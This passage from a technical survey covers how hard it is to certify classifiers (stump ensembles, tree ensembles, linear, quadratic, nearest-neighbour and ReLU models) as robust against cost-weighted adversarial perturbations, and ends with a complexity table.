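When features have different prices, the easy l_0 check on stumps becomes the 0-1 knapsack problem. Suppose changing the features in the three-feature example costs 5, 5 and 6 dollars, and the attacker has 10 dollars. The l_0 method picks the largest drop first, so it spends 6 dollars on the third feature and can't afford another. It stops at a score of 2 and certifies the input, which is wrong because changing the first two features costs exactly 10 dollars and brings the score to −1. Picking the largest drop per dollar fails in the same way.

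Any knapsack problem can be written as this check on stumps, with the perturbation budget each change uses as an item's weight and the resulting drop in the classifier's score as its value, so the check is NP-complete. Linear classifiers with limited feature ranges become hard to check for the same reason, since each feature can then change the score by at most a fixed amount and uses a fixed share of the budget to do so.

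By contrast, weighting each feature's change by a fixed amount per unit, as Lowd and Meek do, only rescales the features, so linear classifiers remain easy to check. Stump ensembles were already hard to check under l_1 and remain so.

Fixed prices are manageable if the numbers are small, because the knapsack table that gives an exact answer for stumps has one column for each possible amount spent. A budget of 1,000 dollars needs 1,001 columns if prices are in whole dollars and 100,001 if they are in cents. Rounding prices down to whole dollars keeps the smaller table sound. A voting ensemble is easy to check with any prices if no two trees share a feature, because the best attack still targets the cheapest majority of trees.

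### Separate limits and low-cost features

Threat models without a shared budget avoid the knapsack problem. The simplest sets a separate limit on how much each feature can change, so the permitted perturbations form a box. For stumps, the verifier still finds the minimum for each feature independently and adds them up, as under l_infinity.

A box can also replace a real budget if it contains every attack the budget allows. With a budget b and a price a_i per unit of change, the attacker could spend everything on feature i, so the box must let that feature change by at least b/a_i. A smaller box would leave out attacks that spend most of the budget on one feature. The box is sound but loose, because it also lets the attacker spend the whole budget on every feature at once.

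Limiting both the number of changed features and the size of each change often fits the threat more closely. For stumps, the verifier finds the largest drop each feature can cause within its allowance, then adds up the K largest drops. In the three-feature example with K = 1 and an allowance of 0.55, the worst drop is 5. With no limit on the size of the change, it would be 7.

Another option is to list the features that the attacker can easily change and hold the rest fixed. In the data Calzavara and colleagues used, 8 of 15 features were easy to change for spam accounts on Twitter, and 4 of 25 for spam links. Their verifier treats any leaf that requires changing a fixed feature as infinitely far away, which adds almost no running time.

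Unrestricted tree ensembles are also easier to verify when the attacker can easily change only a few features. Twenty trees with 32 leaves each contain 620 tests. Suppose 100 of these tests involve four easily changed features, with 25 different thresholds on each. These thresholds divide the attacker's options into 26^4 (about 457,000) boxes, which is few enough to check one by one.

*Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* defines a redundancy property that divides the low-cost features into groups and requires an attacker to change at least one feature in every group to overturn a confident prediction. For a stump ensemble and a single input, a verifier can check this by totaling the largest drops in each group, then adding up all the group totals except the smallest. The original property is stricter because it must hold for every input, including those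 outside the test set.

### Exact costs and workable verifiers

An NP-hard check may still be practical. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which searches for the parts of a neural network responsible for a behaviour, used the exact verifier α,β-CROWN with a 45-second limit per query. In its main input-robustness experiments, 1% to 5% of queries timed out, depending on the dataset. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* notes that checking robustness at one fixed radius may be much easier than finding the smallest attack. It also recommends considering verification time when choosing a training method.

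The fast l_2 method for quadratic classifiers doesn't extend to polynomial classifiers of higher degree. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) measures the difficulty of verifying these by the Euclidean distance degree, which is the number of points, including those with complex coordinates, that an algebraic method must consider to find the nearest point on the decision boundary. With ten features, this number is 20 for a typical quadratic boundary and 3,069 for a typical cubic one. The algebraic method is slow when the number is large, but a faster method may exist.

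In the table, d is the number of features, n the number of leaves, T the number of stumps, m the number of trees and N the total number of nodes. The l_0 entry for linear classifiers assumes bounded ranges, and the quadratic and nearest-neighbour rows assume unbounded ranges.

| Classifier | l_0 | l_1 | l_2 | l_infinity | Workable verifier for the hard cases | Open or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
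| Linear | O(d log d) | O(d) | O(d) | O(d) | not needed | none |
| Single tree | O(dn) | O(dn) | O(dn) | O(dn) | not needed | none |
| Stump ensemble | O(T + d log d) | NP-complete | NP-complete | O(T log T) | rounded budget table, then MILP | open: whether the attack question is in NP for fractional p |
| Large-spread trees, votes | O(N + m log m) | O(N + m log m) | O(N + m log m) | O(N + m log m) | not needed | open: accuracy with many labels |
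| Large-spread trees, added scores | O(N²) | NP-complete | NP-complete | O(N) | rounded budget table | disputed: Calzavara and colleagues call the l_0 check NP-hard, but their proof needs exponentially large ensembles |
| Unrestricted trees, added scores | strongly NP-complete | strongly NP-complete | strongly NP-complete | strongly NP-complete | MILP for small ensembles, multi-level bound for larger ones | open: tightness of the l_1 and l_2 bounds for hundreds of deep trees |
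| Quadratic | NP-hard | NP-hard | polynomial | NP-hard | l_2 check for l_1, semidefinite programme for l_infinity | open: whether a fast l_infinity method can improve on the √(log d) factor |
| One nearest neighbour, Euclidean | NP-complete | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | trying every set of features for small l_0 budgets | open: the l_2 check with three or more neighbours and more than two labels |
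| ReLU network | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete | bound propagation with branch and bound | disputed: a 2024 paper suggests that l_2 may be harder than NP, but a quadratic programme gives a short certificate |
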